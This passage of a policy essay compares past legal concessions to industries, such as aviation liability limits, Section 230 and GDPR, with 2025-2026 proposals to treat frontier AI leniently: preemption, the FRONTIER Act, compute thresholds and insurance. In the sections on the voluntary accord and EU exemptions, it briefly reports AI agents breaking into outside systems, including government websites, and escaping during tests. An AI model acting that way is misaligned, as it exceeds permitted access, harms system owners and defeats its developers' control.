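Tabarrok concludes that the Act appears to have been a "win-win" for the industry and for safety. That goes further than the evidence, because the study deliberately holds the manufacturer's effort fixed. It therefore cannot show whether manufacturers invested less in safety after the Act, as Helland and Tabarrok's own model predicts they would when their liability is reduced. A company designing an aircraft today knows its liability will end after 18 years.

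Pilot error causes more than two-thirds of small-aircraft accidents, according to GAO, so it makes sense to leave more of the risk with pilots. The same reasoning does not justify shielding companies from claims by people who cannot protect themselves, such as Kenneth Zeran, who could not stop strangers from posting his telephone number.

### Venture investment after changes in copyright and privacy law

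In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that would store customers' programmes on the company's servers instead of in a box at home. Television companies sued for copyright infringement and won at first, but in August 2008 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ruled for Cablevision. The decision reassured investors in cloud computing companies, whose customers might also store copyrighted files on the companies' machines.

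In *Lost in the Clouds*, Lerner and Rafert (2015) compared venture investment in American and European cloud companies before and after the ruling. They estimated that the ruling, along with less favourable ones in France and Germany, brought American companies between $728 million and about $1.3 billion of extra investment over two and a half years. The effect was especially clear in the Second Circuit's states and among companies that store customers' files. Internet companies in general had no such increase, which makes it more likely that the ruling was the cause.

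The European comparison group was small, however. Investment in European cloud companies averaged $7 million a quarter before the ruling and $8.9 million after it, so a few deals could have changed the trend. The American average rose from $131 million to about $185 million, an increase of about $540 million over ten quarters. That is less than even the lowest estimate of the ruling's effect. If these estimates are right, American investment would have fallen without the ruling, to between $55 million and $112 million a quarter. This is possible, because venture investment generally fell during the financial crisis, but nobody can observe it directly.

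The study's funding also matters, because a trade group, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, commissioned Lerner's original 2011 version to find out whether investors had put more money into American companies. The group's members included Google and Microsoft, according to IP-Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Seen Boosting Cloud Computing Investment* (2011). Harvard Business School and a research network in Toulouse helped pay for the 2015 version. Lerner and Rafert disclose all this and report many checks on their results. They acknowledge that they cannot say whether society gained, since the ruling may have reduced investment in new films and programmes.

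The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, lets researchers study the opposite change, a stricter rule. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared European technology ventures with American ones in the months before and after that date. Monthly investment deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States, according to a summary from INFORMS, the publisher of their journal. They report that the effect was strongest for new companies and for those that relied on data or sold to consumers.

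European investment stayed roughly flat while investment elsewhere grew, according to AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR*, and start-ups that sold privacy and security products gained. The American ventures were an imperfect comparison group because the GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in Europe.

Later work suggests that much of the decline came from American investors. The amount they put into EU deals fell by 13 percent, or about $1.6 billion a year, while European investors showed no significant decline, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. The American pullback eased over time as investors began to adapt. But the data in the underlying paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), end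 in 2019, less than two years after the GDPR took effect, so they don't show whether the gap closed.

If the effect on new companies was real, it supports lighter duties for newcomers, but it is weaker evidence for exempting a company like Google, which does not depend on venture capital.

### Tariffs in Turkey and in Napoleon's France

Economists have tested the infant-industry argument on tariffs for much longer. Krueger and Tuncer (1982), in *An empirical test of the infant industry argument*, studied Turkish manufacturing. If protection had helped young industries learn, the more protected ones should have increased their output per unit of input faster than the others. They showed no systematic tendency to do so. This does not rule out that protection could benefit some industries, because Turkey's trade policy may have given protected firms little reason to improve, as Tornell's model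 would predict.

The economist Ann Harrison challenged the result in 1994. According to *An Empirical Test of the Infant Industry Argument: Comment* (2011), a summary on an economics blog, Krueger and Tuncer had presented their figures without a formal statistical test, and simple correlations in the same data linked more protection to faster productivity growth. Harrison's objection weakens the case against protection but does not establish that protection worked. A government may protect the industries it already expects to grow, which would produce the same correlation. Even if the tariffs sped up learning, the gain might not have been worth what buyers paid, which was Bastable's point.

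The Napoleonic Wars provide a better test, because the amount of protection depended on the course of the war. Napoleon tried to keep British goods out of Europe, but smugglers found new routes, which made British cotton yarn much more expensive to bring into the north of the French Empire than into the south. Northern spinners therefore gained more protection, though no official had chosen to favor them.

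Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found that the better-protected regions expanded mechanised cotton spinning more than the others and remained more active in it long after the wars. They also had higher industrial value added per person until the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later. According to an earlier abstract quoted in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, firms in regions with more spinning capacity after the wars were more productive 30 years later.

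One reason the help worked may be that running a mechanised mill took practice. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2024), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, used records of individual French plants to show that the people running early mills learned to organise production by trial and error. A mill that had to compete with British yarn at once might have closed before its managers finished learning.

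This is strong evidence that temporary help can have lasting benefits, but only the north's extra protection ended with the war, because France banned most imports of cotton yarn and cloth for years after 1815. Still, French cotton exports grew after the peace, which suggests that some of the industry could compete abroad.

Juhász warns against applying the result to countries that already lead in a technology. She told the American Economic Association (2017) that American steelmakers can hardly claim they never had a chance to learn how to make steel. The French spinners were copying machines that already worked in Britain. A company developing a new technology has nobody to copy, so protection from foreign rivals would not help it catch up. It might still need relief from a rule for other reasons, such as the cost of lawsuits.

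### Whether lenient law made Silicon Valley

In *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), the law professor Anupam Chander makes the broadest claim for concessions to internet companies. He argues that American judges and legislators changed the law around 2000 to promote internet businesses, much as nineteenth-century judges had done for industry. (This account of the nineteenth-century judges is Horwitz's, and Schwartz's reading of the cases has since called it into question.) Chander argues that Europe and Asia held back their own companies with strict liability for platforms, inflexible copyright and strong privacy rules.

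Chander's argument covers three of the concessions in the count: Section 230, the copyright safe harbor and the decision to leave privacy to the industry. He argues that together they meant American start-ups "did not fear a mortal legal blow", according to UC Davis School of Law's *Professor Chander Cited in Ars Technica*. These companies could try out a service first and deal with its legal problems once they had money for lawyers. Chander acknowledges that Google supported this research with grants.

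The timing fits and the mechanism is plausible, but the United States relaxed several rules within a few years, so a comparison with Europe cannot show which of them mattered. Without Section 230, the copyright safe harbor might have been enough for YouTube, and neither rule would have done much for an online shop. The EU also had a hosting exemption from 2000, so the two systems differed less than the contrast between lenient and strict law suggests.

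American companies had other advantages too. Chander himself mentions the large home market and well-developed capital markets in an interview with the browser company Brave. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the follow-up study on the GDPR, count 137 venture funds of more than $1 billion in the United States and 11 in the EU. Europe's start-ups also had to deal with many languages and national laws. With only two large economies to compare, and so many differences between them, nobody can tell how much of the result one statute caused. Lerner and Rafert are more convincing on this point, despite their weak European comparison group, because they could look for effects within the United States, on the kinds of company and places the ruling affected most.

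### Harms that nobody measured

Commercial and government databases record patents and venture deals, but the harm that a waived rule would have prevented rarely appears in any database, and sometimes the victims never learn what caused it. A study that counts only patents and deals will tend to make a concession look better than it was and a new rule look worse than it was.

Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing implants cost between $4.1 billion and $11.9 billion a year, depending on how widely hospitals would have adopted them. They warn that this estimate does not fully account for the failures that patients were spared. Their later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits also appear to lead firms to develop safer devices. Similarly, the studies of the GDPR count the deals that investors did not make but put no value on the privacy that Europeans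 gained. The widely varying estimates of what the nuclear liability cap is worth show how hard it is to price a harm that rarely happens.

Helland and Tabarrok could measure harm because federal investigators record aircraft accidents. Accidents fell when the right to sue ended, contrary to the usual fear that they would rise. Better records might therefore strengthen the case for some concessions and weaken it for others. Governments could require companies to report accidents or complaints as a condition of lenient treatment, which would at least provide evidence for a later review.

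There is even less evidence on what happens when a mature industry loses its concession. Most of these studies measure the effects of a government or court granting relief, or of a new burden arriving. Withdrawing relief may not simply reverse the effect of granting it. An industry that needed help to survive its first lawsuits may later have the money and experience to manage without it, or it may depend on the concession even more, as Coate and Morris's model implies. The Supreme Court created a possible test in 2014, when it ruled against Aereo, a company that streamed television broadcasts, and revived some of the uncertainty that the Cablevision decision had removed. Lerner and Rafert's data stop in 2010, so they don't cover the effects of that ruling.

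Withdrawals are also hard to study because they usually affect all the large companies at once. FOSTA narrowed Section 230 for every American website, so researchers had no unaffected American competitor to compare with Craigslist. After the Wayfair decision, researchers could compare online sellers just above South Dakota's sales threshold with sellers just below it. That might show how the tax affected small shops, but not how it affected Wayfair and its largest competitors, which were all far above the threshold.

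## Leniency toward frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

Congress has never required developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to show that a model is safe before releasing it. People can disagree about whether this is already a concession, since aircraft makers face such a requirement but ordinary software companies do not. In 2025 and 2026, federal politicians argued mostly about a further concession, preemption, in which federal law would displace the rules that states were writing.

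### What governments granted, proposed and refused

| Measure | Main reason given | Expiry | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on state AI laws (2025) | Differing state rules would slow the industry | 10 years | Senate voted it down |
| Liability shield for AI tools that professionals use (RISE Act, June 2025) | Unclear liability discourages useful tools | None | Proposed |
| Waivers of federal rules for AI products (SANDBOX Act, September 2025) | Old rules may not suit new products | 2 years each, up to 10 | Proposed |
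| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | State laws burden a national industry | None | In force |
| White House framework (March 2026) | American leadership in AI | None | Proposed |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | One national standard | 3 years | Sponsors introduced its frontier rules separately |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | One national standard for catastrophic risk | None listed | Proposed, under revision |
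| Voluntary accord (September 2026) | Companies can police themselves | None reported | In force |
| EU research exemption (2024) | Freedom to do research | None | In force, scope disputed |
| EU delay to high-risk duties (July 2026) | Technical standards were not ready | December 2027 and August 2028 | In force |

The main reasons for leniency toward frontier AI do not include AI companies being too weak to bear ordinary rules. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump promised that his administration would not "hinder or stifle the Growth of this incredible Industry". An industry's success will not end such a concession, because that success is the reason for granting it.

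On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year bar on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

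The order can still make a state law expensive to defend. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a lighter one before any court had ruled. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its framework would stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC disputes that the commission has the power to override state law.

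### Preemption becomes narrower

Congressional supporters of preempting state AI laws asked for less with each attempt. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that limited preemption to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have suspended state rules on the development of AI models, including a California law that makes companies publish summaries of their training data. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter".

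The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, would displace state law in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. In return, developers would have federal duties in all three. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI. But the three-year limit seems to have been dropped, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists no expiry date for preemption. The bill does limit how long the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, since a final order would lapse after 90 days without a fresh finding.

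On November 19 Trahan's office announced a change to "floor" preemption, under which stricter state laws would survive. This would remove most of the concession, though the full text is not yet public. In October Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had circulated its own draft, which would override some state laws, including SB 53, California's frontier safety law. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the preemption wording, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

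The November elections made broad preemption less likely. Democrats gained six governorships and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unpassed bills expire with the old Congress, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will still need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and they are far short of the 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes needed to override a veto. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) also describes a split between Democrats who favour compromise and those who want sweeping regulation.

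### The accord and the European exemptions

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. They had recently disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. In OpenAI's case, those systems included government websites. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to pass two AI safety bills quickly.

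Like the web advertisers' scheme of 2000, the accord binds only the companies that join. It may also expose them to antitrust suits, a problem that companies obeying a statute do not face. After Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow the development of their models, four subscribers sued them and two other companies, alleging that a coordinated slowdown breaks antitrust law.

In Europe, the concessions are exceptions to an existing law. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, delaying those due to start in August 2026 by 16 months and those due in August 2027 by 12 months. The Act also excludes research and testing done before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the tests in which agents escaped. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic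 and OpenAI as soon as that month, so officials may soon have to decide what the exclusion covers.

### Whether AI developers are fragile

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing. But it made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. One of the industry's leading firms is not yet mature by the test of steady profits.

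But compliance would add little to those costs. If audits and reports cost Anthropic $100 million a year, that would be about 0.15 percent of revenue at its current rate of sales. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fines reach $1 million a day for each violation, so a violation lasting a full year would cost at most $365 million, or about two days of the company's revenue. A rule that delayed its best model by six months would be a much heavier burden, and a developer could fairly object to it on grounds other than fragility.

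The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, places fewer requirements on smaller developers. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must report serious incidents and publish a report on each such model when it releases it. Annual audits apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures are adequate.

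The bill might still unintentionally cover a small company that adapts a large open model. It counts the computing used in the original training run as well as in later modifications, and it does not clearly exempt a company that modifies a model someone else trained.

Open-model developers have another reason to want protection. Once they publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, they cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. The White House's proposed limit on liability for users' misconduct would therefore help them more than it would help a company that runs its model on its own servers. Suppliers of implant materials won similar protection in 1998, but only if their material was not defective. A model that readily helps someone attack a hospital's computers might well count as defective.

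### Carson's lesson from Section 230

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told a Senate committee in March 2026 that Congress was about to repeat the mistake it had made with internet platforms. His testimony, published as *Learning From Section 230*, sets out two views of where Section 230 went wrong. One is that platforms never needed immunity for users' posts, because judges could have worked out fair rules case by case. The other is that Congress passed a defensible law, but the court in *Zeran v. America Online* stretched it to protect companies that knew about a harm and did nothing.

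Carson thinks the result was the same either way. He calls Section 230 a "meta-law", a law that settles who will govern an industry rather than how. Such a law keeps courts and states from learning, because courts dismiss cases instead of developing rules for the harms, and states cannot try out rules of their own. The industry grows strong enough to resist any correction, so the first meta-law "often becomes the last major law". He argues that preempting state AI laws without federal rules to replace them would have the same effect, only faster.

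The record partly supports Carson, since Congress has narrowed Section 230 only once. But he goes too far in calling the law "frozen in place", since courts have for years been allowing more design claims to proceed. The two views are also in tension, because if a court made the decisive error in Zeran, leaving AI to the courts is not obviously safe. Carson could answer that an ordinary common-law mistake is easier to correct, because other states' courts need not follow it.

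His warning fits the White House's proposed limit on developers' liability better than it fits the FRONTIER Act, which did not exist when he testified. That bill sets federal duties in place of the state rules it displaces and leaves general laws, such as negligence law, alone.

### Section 230 and the output of AI models

Carson argues that Section 230 does not protect the output of a large language model, because the law covers only information provided by somebody else, and the company chose the training data, tuned the model and set the parameters under which it answers. If a user posts an AI-written libel on a social network, the network may still be protected as the host, but the company whose model wrote the libel should not be. This resembles the Roommates.com decision, in which a site lost its protection for content it had helped to create.

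An AI company could reply that its model only rearranges what other people have written. Its best precedent may be O'Kroley v. Fastcase, a 2016 appeals decision that Carson lists among those extending the immunity. Google's software had run together text from two unrelated court cases in a search result, making a man appear to have been involved in a child indecency case, and the court held that Section 230 protected Google. That situation is similar to a chatbot accurately summarising a libellous web page, but much less similar to a chatbot inventing an accusation, because no other person provided the invented accusation.

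The text of Section 230 supports Carson's reading, but it also seemed to allow distributor liability until the court in Zeran ruled that out. Carson therefore wants Congress to pass a bill stating that the section does not cover generative AI. If Congress does nothing and judges extend the protection, AI developers will gain a liability shield that Congress never voted for and that has no expiry date.

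### The case for leniency

CCIA, the trade group that commissioned Lerner's study of cloud investment, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that federal preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, an estimate based on the group's own assumptions, so the total is a poor measure of what it costs to comply with the state laws.

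The patchwork of state laws on catastrophic risk is much smaller. Trahan's office names three laws, from California, New York and Illinois, as examples of what the FRONTIER Act would displace. A company that can train a frontier model can file three sets of reports. The argument against a patchwork is stronger for a small business that uses AI to screen job applicants in a dozen states, but the FRONTIER Act would leave that business under state law.

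Competition with China is a better reason for caution about rules that delay new models than about rules that require reports. The competition argument also has no clear end date, as was true for launch indemnity, so legislators who accept it should expect to hear it again at every renewal.

Others argue that AI needs no special rules because the common law already covers it. A 2025 ruling in Georgia gives this view some support. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. The court ruled for OpenAI under ordinary libel law, without needing Section 230. Ordinary law can handle a case of this size, but it would work less well after a disaster that cost more than the developer could pay, and courts usually act only after someone has been hurt. Anyone who relies on the common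 law also has a reason to oppose liability shields, which would take cases away from the courts.

Strict rules can also last, as Europe's rules on engineered crops did, but AI laws have so far been easier to loosen. Colorado replaced its law weeks before it was due to take effect, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties just before the first of them were due to begin. In both places, companies could argue against the rules before they had spent money on complying. A rule that had been in force for ten years would probably be harder to relax, because auditors and compliance departments would depend on it for work.

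### A threshold that drifted the wrong way

Under the FRONTIER Act, a model that exceeds 10^26 operations falls under federal duties without a new vote. Forecasters had expected such limits to cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time.

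To allow for this, the bill would let the official in charge raise the threshold by regulation and require the official to consider doing so at least every two years. It gives no power to lower the threshold.

Developers then learned to build more capable models with less compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The bill also counts later stages of training, but those models would still fall below its limit because Anthropic's figure already includes those stages, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply to that post points out that the largest Claude models may still exceed the limit.

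*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model from just above the 10^26 limit, which California adopted in September 2025, with about an eighth of the computing by December 2026. By the FRONTIER Act's first mandatory review, two years after it passed, the same ability would need only a thirty-sixth of the original computing.

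If a company trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and, a year later, an equally capable one with 3.3 × 10^25, it must publish a safety report on the first but not the second, although they pose much the same risk. The company remains a frontier developer because of the older model, but most of its duties apply only to models above the compute threshold. The exemption has thus grown without a vote, and narrowing it again would take an act of Congress.

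Since June, Anthropic has recommended a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the 10^26 threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, which makes the recommendation more credible. But if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a tenfold cut would offset only about fifteen months of improvement. The lower threshold would also cover many weaker models from less efficient companies.

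*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using computing power only as a first filter, which regulators should update and combine with other measures. Spending could be one of those measures, and the bill already uses it to sort developers into tiers. If the rules covered every general-purpose model from a developer that spent more than $1 billion, training a model more efficiently would not exempt it. Auditors can check a company's spending, whereas most laboratories keep their training figures secret.

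OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed basing voluntary limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan sees some merit in this but notes that the measure misses what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. A legal limit based on loss could therefore also track a model's abilities less closely over time, as companies shifted more of their training to reinforcement learning.

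### Which concessions look likely to last

Among the sixteen older concessions, change was most clearly associated with whether the leading companies could give up the concession without losing much. The table scores the AI measures on this feature and on two that were more weakly associated with change. The other two features hardly apply, because none of the AI measures costs a government much tax revenue and judges created none of them.

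| Measure | Scandal has drawn attention to it | Organised group would lose by it | Leading companies could give it up cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year bar on state laws | No | Yes, the states | No |
| RISE Act shield | No | Yes, lawyers for injured clients | No |
| SANDBOX Act waivers | No | Partly, federal agencies | No |
| Executive Order 14365 | No | Yes, the states | Partly |
| White House limit on developers' liability | No | Yes, states and injured people's lawyers | No |
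| Three-year preemption in the June draft | No | Yes, the states | Partly |
| FRONTIER Act preemption, July version | No | Yes, the states | Yes |
| Voluntary accord | Yes, agents' break-ins | No | Yes |
| EU research exemption | Yes, agents' break-ins | No | No |
| EU delay to high-risk duties | No | No | Partly |

These judgements concern measures that are at most two years old, several of which may never become law. They suggest that governments could replace the accord with binding rules fairly easily, because its signatories have already agreed to outside audits. But reliable voluntary compliance could also make binding rules seem less urgent, as it did with engineered food.

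A liability limit would be harder to remove once developers had priced their products and published their weights relying on it. The SANDBOX Act's waivers might also outlast their two-year terms, since a company with a product on the market would ask for renewal each time. How long the executive order lasts depends more on elections than on any of these features, because one party's president issued it and the next president can revoke it without Congress.

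### Conditions, insurance and liability that grows

One of Carson's three proposals for filling the gap that preemption would leave is to protect companies from some claims if an independent reviewer has examined their systems. California took a step towards this in September 2026 with a law that creates a framework for certifying AI evaluators. The RISE Act has a weaker version of this safe harbor, in which a developer earns protection largely by publishing information about its model.

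Conditions achieve little if they are too easy to meet, which was the Copyright Office's complaint about the safe harbor for websites. Reviewers paid by the companies they review have a reason to be lenient, and the FRONTIER Act would reduce their legal risk if they were. According to PolicyRisk, a site that analyses bills, licensed verifiers would receive broad immunity from suits over the harms they assess, except where wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. The bill, which is meant to regulate AI, would thus also shield the young verification industry from liability. Congress could give that shield an expiry date and see whether insurers were willing to cover verifiers without it.

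His second proposal is compulsory liability insurance, with premiums that depend on a system's abilities and risks. Suppose the law required $1 billion of cover, the amount of property damage that counts as catastrophic in the FRONTIER Act. If insurers estimated a 1 in 100 chance each year of paying the full amount, the premium would be at least $10 million. Anthropic takes in that much in under two hours, but the premium would be a fifth of sales for a developer with $50 million in annual revenue.

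Insurers have little claims experience with frontier AI and might refuse to offer large amounts of cover. An insurance requirement could therefore lead AI developers to ask for a liability cap like the one for nuclear power. Congress could respond by making large developers share one another's losses, as reactor owners do. This would also give each developer a reason to watch the others. Falling premiums in an insurance market would also be evidence that the industry no longer needed special treatment.

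Carson argues more broadly that accountability should grow with capability. He would let agencies set liability standards for different categories of risk and revise them as the technology changes. A rule written in 2026 would then not have to govern the models of 2036, but the agencies would need a measure of capability, and the computing threshold shows how quickly such a measure can go out of date. The statute would also have to make the agencies' authority clear, unlike the one the FDA relied on to regulate laboratory tests.

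### Where history is a poor guide

The older concessions that governments changed typically lasted about two decades, while Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in one year. The three-year term in the June draft is short by past standards, but efficiency would still increase 216-fold in that time if the recent rate continued. A review scheduled for an industry that matures over decades would come several generations of models too late.

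The politics are also moving faster. Within about a year of Executive Order 14365, break-ins by AI agents had led to an accord, federal subpoenas and a planned European investigation. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in November. If Freitas-Groff is right that attention fades, this interest will not last, but the rules legislators write in the meantime may stay for a long time.

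With older technologies, legislators could also learn from accidents, as Congress did with steamboats. The FRONTIER Act addresses single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or in which a model escapes its developer's control. Some people at the leading companies fear far worse, and Anthropic warns in its share prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The likelihood of such an event is disputed, but legislators cannot count on the first disaster being small enough to learn from. They also cannot recall a dangerous model once copies of its weights are circulating, whereas an agency can ground an aircraft or close a reactor.

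Private lawsuits, which did most to reopen Section 230, may help less with models that a company uses only internally. Such a model has no customers to complain about it, and outsiders may not know that it exists. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. If the lawyers who read the EU's research exemption broadly are right, it leaves much of this internal use unregulated.
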